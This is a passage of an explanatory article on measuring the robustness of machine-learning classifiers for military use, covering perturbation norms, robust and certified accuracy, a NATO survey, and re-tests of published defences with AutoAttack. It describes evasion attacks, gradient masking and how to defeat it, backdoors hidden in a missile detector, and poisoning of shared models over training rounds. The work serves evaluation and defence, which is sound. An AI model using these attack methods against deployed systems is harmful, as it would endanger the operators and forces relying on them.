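# Metrics for the robustness of machine learning in defence and military communications

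## What a robustness metric measures

A robustness metric measures how well a machine-learning model keeps performing when its inputs are noisy or unfamiliar, or when an opponent has altered them. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Many of the models that interest armed forces are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a short recording of a radio signal, and return one label from a fixed list, such as a type of vehicle or transmission. Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples held back from training and count the correct answers. The resulting score holds for data that resemble the training data, so robustness metrics are needed for data that differ from them.

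For example, a developer might train a traffic sign classifier on photographs from a region where it rarely snows, and get excellent results on the photographs held back for testing. In a vehicle driving through a snowstorm, where snow covers part of each sign, the classifier could then misread signs that it would have read correctly in clear weather. It would fail because the test covered different weather, not because of a laboratory mistake or an attack. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives signs in heavy snow as a case of natural change in the data.

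An attacker can do similar damage with changes too small to alter a person's answer. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) tested a neural network (a model built from layers of simple numerical units) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 91.31% of the test photographs correctly. The researchers then searched for a change to each photograph that would switch the network's answer without moving any pixel value by more than 20 on its scale of 0 to 255. They found such a change for 61.5% of the photographs. These figures do not carry over to any system in service, because the changes were calculated alterations to image files and the network is now ten years old.

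Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) wrote *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the US government funds. They found that the US defence community had in many cases neglected evaluation practices that are standard elsewhere in machine learning, and that it often credited models with more capability than they had.

### Robustness and the threat model

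Robustness is the ability of a system to keep its required level of performance when conditions differ from those of its training, or when someone attacks it. Ben Braiek and Khomh identify two things the evaluator must specify, the range of changes to the inputs and the loss of performance that the application can tolerate. They note that a clinical decision aid can tolerate much less than a spam filter. Claims of robustness that omit either item are common, but nobody can check them. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, surveyed several hundred papers and found the notion "ill-defined", with some authors concerned about errors in a model's internal parameters and others about changes to its inputs.

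Brown and colleagues add the condition that performance should fall gradually, not collapse, as the data move away from the training data. They apply this condition both to small disturbances of single inputs, such as blur or background noise, and to distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new sensor or a new type of enemy equipment can cause distribution shift.

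When an opponent causes the change, its range depends on what that opponent can do. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

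Poisoning and evasion attacks happen at different stages. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by slipping mislabelled recordings into a radio classifier's training data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the inputs that the trained model receives in use, for instance by transmitting a weak extra signal over the signal of interest. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Most of the formulas in this field describe evasion and take the trained model as given. A high score in an evasion test therefore gives no assurance about a model whose training data an opponent has tampered with.

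A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal structure. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and justify white-box tests as a way to learn what a worst-case adversary could do. The white-box assumption can be realistic for military equipment, since opponents capture hardware and steal software. A success rate from a black-box test can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed, because the attacker has learned more about it.

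### The size of a change

To claim that a model withstands small changes to its input, an evaluator needs a way to measure those changes. An input to a classifier is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image or the samples of a radio signal. A perturbation, written δ, is another list of the same length that the attacker adds to the input. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any one entry.

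The l∞ and l2 norms of the same change can differ widely. Adding 1 to each of 10,000 pixel values produces a change with an l∞ norm of 1 and an l2 norm of 100. Adding 100 to a single pixel value produces a change for which both norms are 100. An l∞ limit of 8 therefore permits the first change and excludes the second, while any l2 limit either permits both or excludes both. In radio, the l2 norm has a physical meaning because its square is proportional to the energy that the attacker delivers to the receiver. Radio studies usually express it as a power ratio in decibels.

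Changing the norm can reverse a comparison between models. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared an image classifier trained against l2 changes with one trained against changes in several norms at once. The l2-trained classifier was more robust to l∞ changes of up to 2/255 of the pixel range, but the multi-norm classifier was more robust to l2 changes of up to 0.1. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model that resists small changes across the whole input may be much less robust to changes in a few entries, which the available benchmarks leave out.

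Norms also measure change in the recorded data rather than in the world. Brown and colleagues give the example of an audio system, which an evaluator can test by adding artificial noise to a recording or by having a person repeat a phrase against varying background noise. Adding noise to the recording is easier and gives an exact perturbation size, but it may be hard to say which real conditions that size corresponds to.

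### The basic formulas

Let f be the classifier, f(x) the label it returns for an input x, and y the true label. A test set contains n inputs x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so summing it over the test set (Σ) counts the inputs for which the statement is true.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

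clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The minimum perturbation ρ(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on x, where ‖δ‖ stands for the size of δ in the chosen norm:

ρ(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }

If the model already gets x wrong, no change is necessary and ρ(x) = 0. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the evaluation allows the attacker. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change within that budget, which is the share whose minimum perturbation exceeds it:

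robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[ρ(xᵢ) > ε]

An input whose minimum perturbation equals the budget counts as a failure, because the budget allows a perturbation of that size. Scionis and colleagues use the same rule, although they write ρ for robust accuracy itself. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

Attack success rate approaches the matter from the attacker's side:

attack success rate(ε) = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

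Studies differ in which inputs they count as attempts when they calculate an attack's success rate. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 20 of those 80. The success rate is 25% if the evaluator attacks only the 80, but 40% if the evaluator includes all 100 and counts the 20 original errors as successes.

For natural changes, there is often no defined limit on the size of the change to report, so evaluators compare accuracy on clean and altered data. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that divides accuracy on the altered data by accuracy on the clean data. Readers need both accuracies alongside the score to compare models. A model that drops from 50% to 45% scores 0.90, while a model that drops from 95% to 80% scores only 0.84, even though it is more accurate on both sets of data.

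Bastani and colleagues proposed a pair of statistics built on the minimum perturbation:

adversarial frequency(ε) = P[ρ(x) ≤ ε]

adversarial severity(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε]

P is the probability for an input drawn at random from the data, E is an average, and the upright bar means "given that". A tester estimates frequency as the share of test inputs with ρ(x) no larger than ε, and severity as the average of ρ(x) over those inputs. Frequency therefore measures how often the model fails within the budget, and severity measures how large a change those failures took. If ρ(x) refers to the true label, as in the formula above, frequency equals one minus robust accuracy. In the original definition, ρ(x) refers to any change that switches the model's first answer, whether or not that answer was right. The equality does not hold under that definition, and a model whose wrong answers are hard to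 change can have a frequency near zero.

A higher severity is better, contrary to what the name suggests, because it means that larger changes are needed to fool the model. Further training on adversarial examples improved the CIFAR-10 network's severity from 2.82 to 3.88 pixel steps, while frequency fell only slightly, from 61.5% to 59.6%. Bastani and colleagues state the rule correctly but then use "low adversarial severity" to mean mild failures, which have a high value. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats both the rule and the confusing phrase. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses the same name for the average minimum perturbation over all inputs, with no budget. Anyone reading a severity figure in a supplier's report therefore needs to know whether higher is better and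 which inputs the figure covers.

### Upper and lower bounds

All the measures of attack above depend on ρ(x), which usually cannot be calculated exactly for a neural network of useful size. Evaluators instead bound it from both sides, using attacks and proofs.

An attack is a search for a harmful change to an input. If the search succeeds, ρ(x) is no larger than the change it found. If it fails, a better search might still succeed. Accuracy under a particular attack may therefore count inputs that are not robust, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

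A proof covers every change within the budget at once. If the proof goes through, no attacker can succeed on that input within that budget. If it does not, the input may still be robust, because methods of proof are often too coarse to settle the matter. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a completed proof of correct classification, is therefore a lower bound:

certified accuracy(ε) ≤ robust accuracy(ε) ≤ accuracy under a particular attack(ε)

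Suppose a tester has 1,000 inputs, proves robustness for 400 and finds that 650 survive the attack. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%, and the status of 250 inputs is unknown.

The choice of search can greatly change the measured robustness. Bastani and colleagues tested one network for handwritten digits at one budget with several searches. A simple one-step method found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images. An established method gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, and their own method gave 7.15%. They also retrained the network on examples from the established method, but most of the improvement appeared only when measured with that same method. The frequency it measured fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, while the frequency measured by their own method fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%.

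The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls reporting how many adversarial examples an attack found "not acceptable for critical systems". Brown and colleagues describe results from optimised perturbations as a lower bound on a model's robustness. This would be correct if the search were perfect, but a real search gives a result at or above the true value, so a buyer who treats it as a guaranteed minimum will overrate the model.

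### Ten inputs and two models

These measures can disagree. In an invented example, two classifiers, A and B, receive the same ten inputs in the same order, and the tester knows every minimum perturbation exactly.

Model A: 0, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8

Model B: 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4

A zero marks an input that the model already gets wrong, and a value equal to the budget counts as a failure.

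| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 60% | 80% | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Mean minimum perturbation | 5.1 | 3.2 | A |
| Adversarial severity at ε = 2 | 0.75 | 0 | A |
| Adversarial severity at ε = 4 | 0.75 | 3.2 | B |

With a budget of 2, the attacker can make A fail on the three inputs where a change of 1 is enough, but can't make B fail on any input it gets right. With a budget of 4, the attacker can make B fail on all eight inputs it gets right, but can't cause any more failures in A. Severity means little without frequency. At ε = 4, B has the better severity even though it fails on every input, because eight of its failures took a fairly large change and raise the average.

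Which model is more robust depends on the attacker's budget. B is the better choice against an attacker who can manage a change of 2, and A against one who can manage 4. A statement such as "80% robust accuracy" is therefore incomplete without the budget and the norm.

Averaging does not remove the difficulty. The mean minimum perturbation equals the area under a plot of robust accuracy against budget, which for A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 7, or 5.1. It gives weight to every budget at which the model still gets something right, including budgets larger than any real opponent could use. Model A's mean is high because six inputs withstand any change below 8. That is little help to a user whose opponent can make changes of size 2, which are enough to spoil a third of A's correct answers.

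### Curves over budgets

A plot of robust accuracy against ε includes information that a single figure omits. Model A's robust accuracy is 90% for budgets below 1, 60% from 1 to just below 8, and zero from 8 upwards. Model B's is 80% for budgets below 4 and zero from 4 upwards. The curves cross at 1 and at 4.

A user can also read such a plot in reverse, starting from the required performance to find how strong an attack the model can withstand. Brown and colleagues recommend that the Department of Defense read plots this way and prefer models that tolerate larger perturbations before their performance drops below a desired threshold. If the task requires 75% accuracy, model A suffices only for budgets below 1 and model B for budgets below 4. If 50% is enough, A suffices for budgets below 8 and B still only for budgets below 4. The preferred model therefore depends on the required accuracy.

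*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed robustness curves in place of measures at a single point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended them as a check on the test itself. An attack with no limit on its budget should always succeed, so the plot should extend until accuracy reaches zero. A plot that levels off above zero suggests that the attack is faulty. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adopted curves of accuracy and attack success rate because values at chosen budgets may not reflect a model's full behaviour. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 still gave results for only one budget.

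The same researchers showed that reversals like the one between A and B occur in real models. On CIFAR-10, they compared a network trained on adversarial examples with one trained using a loss function designed for robustness. At an l∞ budget of 1/255, a single step on the pixel scale, the adversarially trained network still classified 62% of test images correctly and the other network 57%. The figures were 32% and 43% at 4/255, and 8% and 27% at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range researchers usually use. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in one set and does worse at every budget in the other, so no fixed selection of budgets guarantees a ranking that holds at other budgets.

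More recently, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences and also found that rankings depend on the budget, with 17 defences moving by at least five places in the l2 ranking when it changed. Under the l∞ norm, however, they saw only one pair of models whose curves crossed beyond the customary budget, so a ranking at one budget is sometimes a fair guide to rankings at larger ones.

Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a budget by dividing the area under each model's curve by the area under the curve of an imaginary best model. For each input, the imaginary model's minimum perturbation is the largest that any of the compared models achieved. In the ten-input example, its values are 0, 1, 4, 4 and six 8s, with a mean of 5.7, so model A scores 0.89 and model B scores 0.56. This is a reasonable way to rank models in a research benchmark, but it ranks the wrong model first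 for a user whose opponent cannot exceed a change of 2, for the same reason that the mean does.

Curves are also useful in procurement, because a supplier who knows the test budget may tune a model to it. On two sets of simple images, Risse and colleagues found that a model's curve bent at about the budget for which its developers had trained it, which may mean that training had pushed the minimum perturbations only just past that budget. A supplier might produce a profile like Model B's for an acceptance test with a budget slightly under 4. A tester with only the figure for that budget would record 80% and miss the drop to zero just beyond it.

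### Model scores and mission-level measures

All of these metrics describe a model's own answers. A mission-level measure describes the effect on the military task, such as targets missed or messages lost. How the two relate depends on the rest of the system. Suppose that a radio message consists of twenty bursts, one of which carries the address, and that a classifier labels 95% of bursts correctly. If the errors fall on data bursts that the sender can repeat, the messages only arrive late. If an attacker makes the classifier mislabel every address burst, every message goes astray, and accuracy is still 95%. Conversely, a detector that misses a vehicle in four out of ten video frames may still report every vehicle that passes. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by the extent of a threat and the severity of the outcome, but accuracy does not account for the outcome. Brown and colleagues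 ask evaluators to disturb the real phenomenon as well as the recorded data where they can, and to tell operators the conditions under which they tested a model, so that operators know where its scores apply.

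## The NATO study group that surveyed and tried out robustness metrics

IST-169 was a research task group of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which brings together specialists from several nations to work on a common problem. In 2021, researchers from defence laboratories and universities surveyed robustness metrics for the group, and in 2023 its members applied metrics to military scenarios.

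De Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021) began *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* with a problem for buyers, who may be unable to verify how a supplier trained a commercial system by examining the product. The researchers asked whether someone could train a missile detection system to report nothing for one specific type of missile, in a model too large and complex for anyone to find the manipulation. Such a planted behaviour is called a back door.

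A back door of this kind would hardly change clean accuracy. If two of 1,000 test recordings show the missile in question, missing both lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and if none do, accuracy stays the same. Evasion tests may not detect the back door either, because the opponent only has to fire the right missile. The group therefore planned to study how an attacker could carry out such training, how developers could avoid it, and what documentation would protect a customer.

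De Marchi and colleagues also wanted accountability. Someone reviewing a decision later should be able to verify that it was correct given the information available when it was made, which requires a record of why the system recommended an action based on input from particular sensors. They expected this to require major changes to machine-learning systems, because users at the time could only accept or reject the output.

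### "Robustness in the face of what?"

The survey took its definition of robustness from a draft of ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard published in 2022. The published version defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No one can test a system under every circumstance, so testers have to choose some. The survey distinguished six conditions in answer to the question "robustness in the face of what?" and gave a metric or a characterisation for each.

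The metrics include adversarial frequency and severity for small hostile changes, performance as a tester increases a disturbance step by step, and experiments that expose a system to something new. Two less familiar metrics are the change in an image generator's internal coordinates and the number of training rounds a malicious participant needs to corrupt a shared model.

These measures have different units, such as shares of inputs, pixel steps and training rounds, so they cannot be ranked on a common scale. The survey also includes some characterisations, which describe how a system responds without reducing the response to a number. A characterisation can show a designer where a system needs work, but a buyer who wants a pass mark still has to decide what to measure and what level is acceptable.

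### Four spaces of inputs

The survey also borrowed a way of sorting inputs from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, who described four spaces in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. The input space contains everything the model can accept. For a radio classifier that takes 1,024 numbers at a time, this means every possible list of 1,024 numbers, nearly all of which resemble no transmission. The other three spaces are parts of it:

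- The operational space contains the inputs that the model should expect in its intended use.
- The failure space contains the inputs that it may receive when another part of the system has failed.
- The adversarial space contains the inputs that it may receive when someone attacks it.

Ashmore and colleagues classify a fly on a camera lens as part of the operational space and a cracked lens as part of the failure space. Both may blur the image, but the fly belongs to the environment, while the crack is an equipment fault. The distinction matters for responsibility because a developer who has tested only with working equipment has no evidence of how the system performs with a cracked lens.

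If a test set mixes these spaces, a model's overall accuracy depends on the proportions. Suppose a model is right on 95% of operational inputs, 40% of failure inputs and 10% of adversarial inputs. On a test set with 900 operational inputs and 50 of each other kind, it scores 88%. On a set with 500 operational inputs and 250 of each other kind, it scores 60%. Neither mixture is correct for a military system, because the opponent decides how often to attack. Reporting a separate score for each of the three spaces avoids this problem.

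The spaces also call for different test methods. ISO/IEC published a standard on formal methods for assessing neural networks in 2023, and has drafted a companion on statistical methods. Formal methods, which supply the proofs behind certified accuracy, suit threats from opponents who will look for the worst input. Statistical methods draw conclusions from a sample. They work well for operational inputs if the sample resembles the inputs the system will receive, but an opponent has no reason to choose attacks that resemble the sample.

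### Different users at different stages

The survey argued that the right metric depends on the phase of the system's life cycle and on whether the result is for developers, system designers, security assessors or operators.

A developer choosing between two training methods may test hundreds of versions of a model, and needs a measure that is quick to calculate and sensitive to small differences. Accuracy under one standard attack can be adequate for this even though it overstates robustness, provided that it overstates it about equally for both methods. The same figure isn't adequate for a security assessor, who has to know what a determined opponent could do to the finished product. To decide whether a model needs a second sensor as a backup, for example, a system designer needs to know which faults in the first sensor make the model fail, as well as a score for the model alone.

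Unlike all of them, an operator doesn't know the right answer. Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate all require true labels, which exist for a test set but not for a signal that has just arrived. The operator can know how the model scored in earlier tests, but also needs some indication of whether the current input resembles those test inputs.

A system can estimate the smallest change to an input that would switch the model's answer, even without knowing the true label. Many attacks stop as soon as the model errs, which leaves the altered input just past the boundary between two labels. An unusually small distance to another label can therefore serve as a warning, but a weak one, because some genuine inputs also lie close to the boundary and an attacker who knows about the check can push the input further across.

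De Marchi and colleagues treated robustness in operation as a research problem separate from robustness in training. Military sensors feed data directly into systems for fast analysis and decisions. The researchers wanted sensor input to be unpredictable enough that an opponent could not compromise the analysis with fake data. None of the formulas for a model's accuracy measure this unpredictability, because it is a property of the sensor and how a force uses it.

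### Distance in a generator's latent space

Photographing a vehicle from a slightly different angle may change almost every pixel value, even though a person still sees the same vehicle. Pixel norms therefore give a large distance between the two images. Buzhinsky and colleagues proposed another way to measure distance between images in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, and the survey included it.

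Their method uses a generative model, which is a model that produces new examples resembling its training data. It takes a list of numbers, z, and turns it into an image, g(z). The possible values of z form the model's latent space. Nearby points in this space usually produce images that differ in ways found in the training data, such as the angle or the lighting. The tester starts from a point z whose image has a known label y, and searches for the smallest move that makes the classifier f err:

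ρ_latent(z) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(g(z + δ)) ≠ y }

The formula has the same form as the one for the minimum pixel perturbation, but δ now changes the numbers from which the generator builds the image. The classifier still receives a complete image, and the search can find realistic variations that small pixel changes could not produce.

Buzhinsky and colleagues evaluated several image classifiers in this way, including some trained to resist small pixel changes. Robustness in the latent space was associated with a classifier's ordinary accuracy, not with its conventional adversarial robustness. A supplier who has trained a model to withstand small pixel changes therefore can't assume it will also be more robust to natural variation.

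The latent measure has its own weaknesses. A generator trained only on summer photographs may be unable to produce a vehicle in snow, so the search never tests snow. A long enough move can also turn the picture into a different type of vehicle. The formula then counts an error even though the classifier was right to change its answer. Latent distances also have no physical unit. Many generators draw each entry of z from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical z with 100 entries has a length of about 10, and a move of 1 is about a tenth of that. This gives a rough sense of scale, but a latent distance can't be converted into degrees of rotation or metres of visibility. Distances from different generators are not comparable, so a buyer comparing two classifiers has to test both with the same generator.

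### Rounds needed to poison a shared model

Allied forces that want to train a model together without handing over their recordings can exchange model parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each round, every participant starts from the shared model, trains it further on local data and sends back the resulting change. The group averages the changes, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

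A malicious participant can send a change designed to plant a back door. The survey's metric is the number of rounds the participant needs to poison the model, and a higher number means a more robust system.

A simplified example shows what the number depends on. Let s be the distance that the attacker has moved the shared model towards the planted behaviour, with the attack succeeding when s reaches 1. Ten participants train the model, one of them is malicious, and a rule prevents anyone from contributing a change larger than 0.5. Averaging over ten participants reduces the attacker's contribution to 0.05 per round. Meanwhile, training by the honest participants undoes a share r of the shift accumulated so far:

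s after the next round = (1 − r) × s + 0.05

| Share undone per round (r) | Rounds until the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 4% | 40 |
| 10% | never, because s cannot exceed 0.5 |

Without the rule on the size of changes, the attacker could send a change of 10 and succeed in one round. The metric therefore describes the whole training arrangement, including the number of participants and the rules for accepting their contributions, so the same model could have a very different score in another coalition.

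The example also shows that a test can end too early to reveal a successful attack. A tester who stops after 30 rounds sees no success at either 4% or 10%, although the attack will succeed ten rounds later in one case and never in the other. The tester can accurately report only "no success within 30 rounds". As with attacks on inputs, a better attacker might need fewer rounds, so the measured number is an upper limit on the protection.

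The number becomes useful to a commander once it is converted into time. Twenty rounds take almost three weeks at one round a day, but only twenty minutes at one a minute. The arrangement is safe only if the defenders can detect and remove the malicious participant within that time.

### The 2023 demonstrators

In *Evaluation of Robustness Metrics for Defense of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Roli, Ledda, Julian DeMarchi and nine other researchers built "demonstrator" scenarios and applied robustness metrics to situations of military relevance. They also indicated how the metrics might help to detect and handle attacks. Five of the twelve had also worked on the survey. The public abstract does not identify the scenarios or metrics and reports no results, so it gives no evidence that any metric reliably detected an attack.

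In the abstract, Roli and Ledda named three aims for future research: methods for verifying that a system complies with robustness requirements, mechanisms for accountability, and reliable ways to detect, repel and mitigate attacks. Two years after the survey, the researchers still treated compliance testing as a research problem, so a buyer could take ideas for an acceptance test from their work but not an established procedure.

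### From component scores to a system score

The survey described metrics without ranking them. It also left open how to combine component scores into a score for a whole system, a serious gap for military users, who rarely field a classifier by itself. A surveillance system might use one model to find objects, another to identify them and a third to select which reports to send on.

Suppose each of these three models works on 90% of inputs under some stated attack, and the system succeeds only if all three do. Multiplying the scores gives 72.9%, but this assumes the failures are independent. The system succeeds on 90% of inputs if all three models fail on the same ones, but on only 70% if they always fail on different ones. An opponent who understands the system will try to spread the failures out, since one failure is enough to stop a report.

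When components back each other up, an opponent instead gains by making their failures coincide. If a camera model and a radar model each fail on 10% of inputs and the system needs only one of them, the system would fail on 1% of inputs if the failures were independent. It would fail on 10% if the two models always failed together, as they might if the same attacker had poisoned the training data of both.

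Both calculations also assume that each model's score still applies inside the system, which may be false. For example, a classifier might withstand any change of up to 4 units in its input, but an earlier processing stage might be able to turn a 1-unit change in the sensor data into a 5-unit change. The classifier's score then gives no assurance against an attacker who can change the sensor data by 1 unit. A designer who knows the largest amplification at each stage can work backwards to a safe limit at the sensor, but that limit may be too small to be useful. Without a useful limit, the tester has to attack the assembled system and measure its final output.

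## Re-testing published defences with stronger attacks

Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a published score can be much too high if the attack was weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, checked how often this had happened. They obtained or retrained 49 image classifiers that other researchers had presented as robust, attacked them with AutoAttack, a new set of attacks, and compared the results with the published scores.

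AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 models. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. The survey by de Marchi and colleagues reports these as drops of more than 10% and 30%, which a reader could mistake for shares of the original score. As a share of published robust accuracy, 19 models lost more than 10% and 13 lost more than 30%. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain differences of a point or less but not drops of 30 points.

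The new scores also changed the ranking. Croce and Hein tested 25 of the models on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255. Zhang and Xu had published the highest robust accuracy, followed by Wang and Zhang, then Carmon and colleagues. An older model by Madry and colleagues, trained on adversarial examples, ranked 17th.

| Developers | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Rank before | Rank after |
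|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.5% | 1 | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.9% | 2 | 22 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.5% | 3 | 1 |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% | 17 | 10 |

A buyer relying on the published scores would have preferred Zhang and Xu's model to Carmon and colleagues', although Zhang and Xu's model gets far fewer images right under the stronger attack.

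### How a weak attack inflates a score

Most of the original papers used projected gradient descent (PGD) or a weaker version of it. PGD requires a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows how a small change to each number in the input would raise or lower the loss. PGD changes the input in a direction that raises the loss, brings the changed input back within the budget if necessary, and repeats.

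Croce and Hein identified two causes of failure in this search. The first is a fixed step size, which can make the search jump past a harmful change if it is too large or get stuck near the starting point if it is too small. The search usually stopped improving after a few steps, so running an attack for 1,000 steps is little evidence of its strength. Their improved search starts with large steps and halves them when progress slows.

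The second cause is the loss. A classifier calculates a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities using exponentials. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability of the correct label. Suppose the correct label has a score of 200 and the only other label has a score of 0. The other label's probability is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the number format that neural networks commonly use, so the computer rounds it to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing all the model's scores by 100 changes these probabilities to 88% and 12%. The model still returns the same label for every input, but the attack can now work. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking.

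Croce and Hein proposed a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest score of any other label) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

If a model gives the correct label a score of 200 and the other two labels 120 and 0, the DLR is −80/200, or −0.4. Dividing all three scores by 100, to 2, 1.2 and 0, leaves the DLR at −0.4.

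Pang and colleagues published a robust accuracy of 31.4% for one of their CIFAR-10 models. The improved search left the model's accuracy at 89.48% when it used cross-entropy loss, but reduced it to zero when it used a version of the DLR loss that targeted specific wrong labels.

### Four attacks in one test

AutoAttack runs four searches with fixed settings. Two use the improved gradient search, one with each loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, using only the model's output scores and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four searches.

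The four attacks compensate for each other's failures. For every model, Croce and Hein measured how much higher each attack left accuracy than the best attack did. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for the cross-entropy search, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for the DLR search. A tester who used only one of the first three could therefore have badly overestimated the robustness of some models. Fixed settings also prevent testers from tuning the attacks, even unintentionally, in a way that makes their own model look more robust.

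AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues built a model whose output changes in abrupt jumps, which makes its gradients unreliable for finding such examples, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, but Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten random starts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

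### What adaptive testing adds

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence under test. Suppose a supplier places a filter in front of a classifier to reject suspicious inputs. A standard attack fools the classifier on 800 of 1,000 inputs, and the filter catches 720 of these, so the supplier reports an attack success rate of 8%. This figure applies to an opponent who does not know about the filter, because the standard attack did not try to get past it. An adaptive attacker would search for changes that fool the classifier without triggering the filter. If the attacker finds such changes for 500 of the 1,000 inputs, the success rate is 50%.

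Croce and Hein adapted their attacks to defences that add randomness to the model. The gradient of such a model varies from run to run, so for some models they averaged it over 20 runs before each step of the attack. For another family of models, they attacked the version with the least randomness and reused the altered images on the others. In all nine combinations of model and budget, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published, and in seven of them the difference was more than 10 points.

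In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a review for TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues discuss defences but did not test them. They report that newer white-box attacks defeat defences that hide the gradient, and that a black-box attacker can build a substitute model and use its gradients instead. They think such defences still give some protection, especially if the defender can prevent opponents from obtaining a substitute. A supplier who relies on hidden gradients should therefore have to show how it would stop an opponent from building a substitute model.

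Adaptive testing takes skilled work, and its result depends on the tester's inventiveness. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli looked for a way to save effort by choosing a few attacks to represent the rest. They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images against each of two networks. They measured how each attack altered the images and tested whether these measurements predicted its success and its detection by two filters. A few attacks with very similar formulas formed groups, but others with similar formulas did not. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that leaving out attacks weakens the evaluation of a defence. Their sample was small, so a useful grouping may still exist, but testers have no good reason to assume one.

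### Comparing the attacks themselves

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) examined why it was hard to tell which attacks were strong. Developers of new attacks had tested them on different models and reported different measures. One might report a success rate of 60% at a budget of 8/255, and another a median perturbation of 6/255, meaning that the attack succeeds on half the inputs at that budget. These two figures do not show which attack is better. Programmers had also rewritten attacks for public software libraries without checking that their versions matched the originals. Attacks also differed in how much computation they used, because some restart several times or need several calculations per step.

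AttackBench tests attacks on the same models and data and limits their computation. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image. This is enough for 1,000 steps of a simple attack, because each step uses a forward pass to calculate the model's answer and a backward pass to calculate the gradient.

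They also proposed a measure called optimality, which covers a range of budgets. For each image, they took the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found, and treated these changes as the work of an imaginary best attack. Scionis and colleagues used a similar idea to compare models. The optimality of an attack on one model is:

optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (c × ε₀ − area under the best attack's curve)

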